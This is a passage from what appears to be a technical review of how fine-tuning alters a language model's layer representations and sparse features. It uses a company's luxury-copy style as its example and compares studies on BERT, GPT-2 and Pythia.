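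At layer 22, the ratio ranged from 5.3 for Hollywood glamour to 15.2 for the children's copy, with luxury copy between 6 and 8. Blackwell interprets this to mean that the model had to change most for styles furthest from ordinary English. If so, luxury tone needed only a moderate change, perhaps because the base model had already been trained on plenty of formal prose.

Blackwell then grouped the features that both models used by which passages activated them together. One group of 107 features responded to luxury copy, legal boilerplate, fitness copy, mid-century design copy and Hollywood glamour. Blackwell attributes this to the formal or assertive sentences in these texts, such as "WARRIOR BCAA is fuel for the relentless" from a fitness supplement advert. But the groups overlapped heavily, scoring 0.061 on a measure of separation whose maximum is 1, so another grouping method might have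 divided the features differently.

This result is tentative, but it is a reason for the luxury team to extend the earlier formality check to contracts and fitness adverts, and to run it before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raises the scores of contracts as much as those of luxury copy, the layer has probably become more sensitive to formality in general.

Some groups of features had almost no measured effect when Blackwell switched them in or out. The largest effect on any passage from a group of 11 features active only in the fine-tuned model was 0.008. Another group, with seven features that both models used, had an average effect of −0.002. A group of 134 features for warm, narrative styles had a largest effect of 0.65, but its average was only 0.006, so it also had little effect on most passages. The luxury group was not among those Blackwell called inert, but the result is a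 reason to check whether features that appear during fine-tuning affect the copy at all.

### Task, model and measure

Four of these studies, by Merchant and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, Jain and colleagues, and Tsatsos, trained new probes after fine-tuning. All four found that most of the information they tested for was still readable, although Jain and colleagues found exceptions at the higher learning rate. None tested tone. There is also broad agreement that later layers usually change more, though exceptions include some of the Pythia runs and the Marcus Aurelius LoRA.

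The disagreements about how deep and how large the change is have several causes, because some of the studies varied one factor while holding the others fixed:

- **Task:** Merchant and colleagues used one model and one measure, but parsing altered BERT from layer 4 or 5 and sentence inference mainly near the top.
- **Model:** Billa used the same training text for every model. By a second measure of similarity, the last layer accounted for 98% of the change across the sampled depths in GPT-2 and 47% in Pythia-160m.
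- **Measure:** Chopra's cosines for the same layer, after the same training, were 0.960 for activations and 0.557 for features.

Differences between studies are harder to explain when the studies differ in many ways at once. Tsatsos found rotation at every layer, while Merchant and colleagues found little change in BERT's early layers after two of their three tasks. The main reason may be that Tsatsos studied distillation on 800,000 samples, which is much heavier training than Merchant and colleagues used. But Tsatsos also measured the angle of one direction, while Merchant and colleagues measured the correlation between thousands of cosines, and a layer can rotate as a whole without changing any of those cosines.

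Based on this evidence, a new probe trained on layer 20 of the company's model after fine-tuning will probably detect the luxury tone about as well as one trained before. The luxury direction will probably rotate somewhat, as will directions unrelated to luxury. The size of the change is much harder to predict, because no study has measured how fine-tuning on a single commercial style affects a linear probe for that style.
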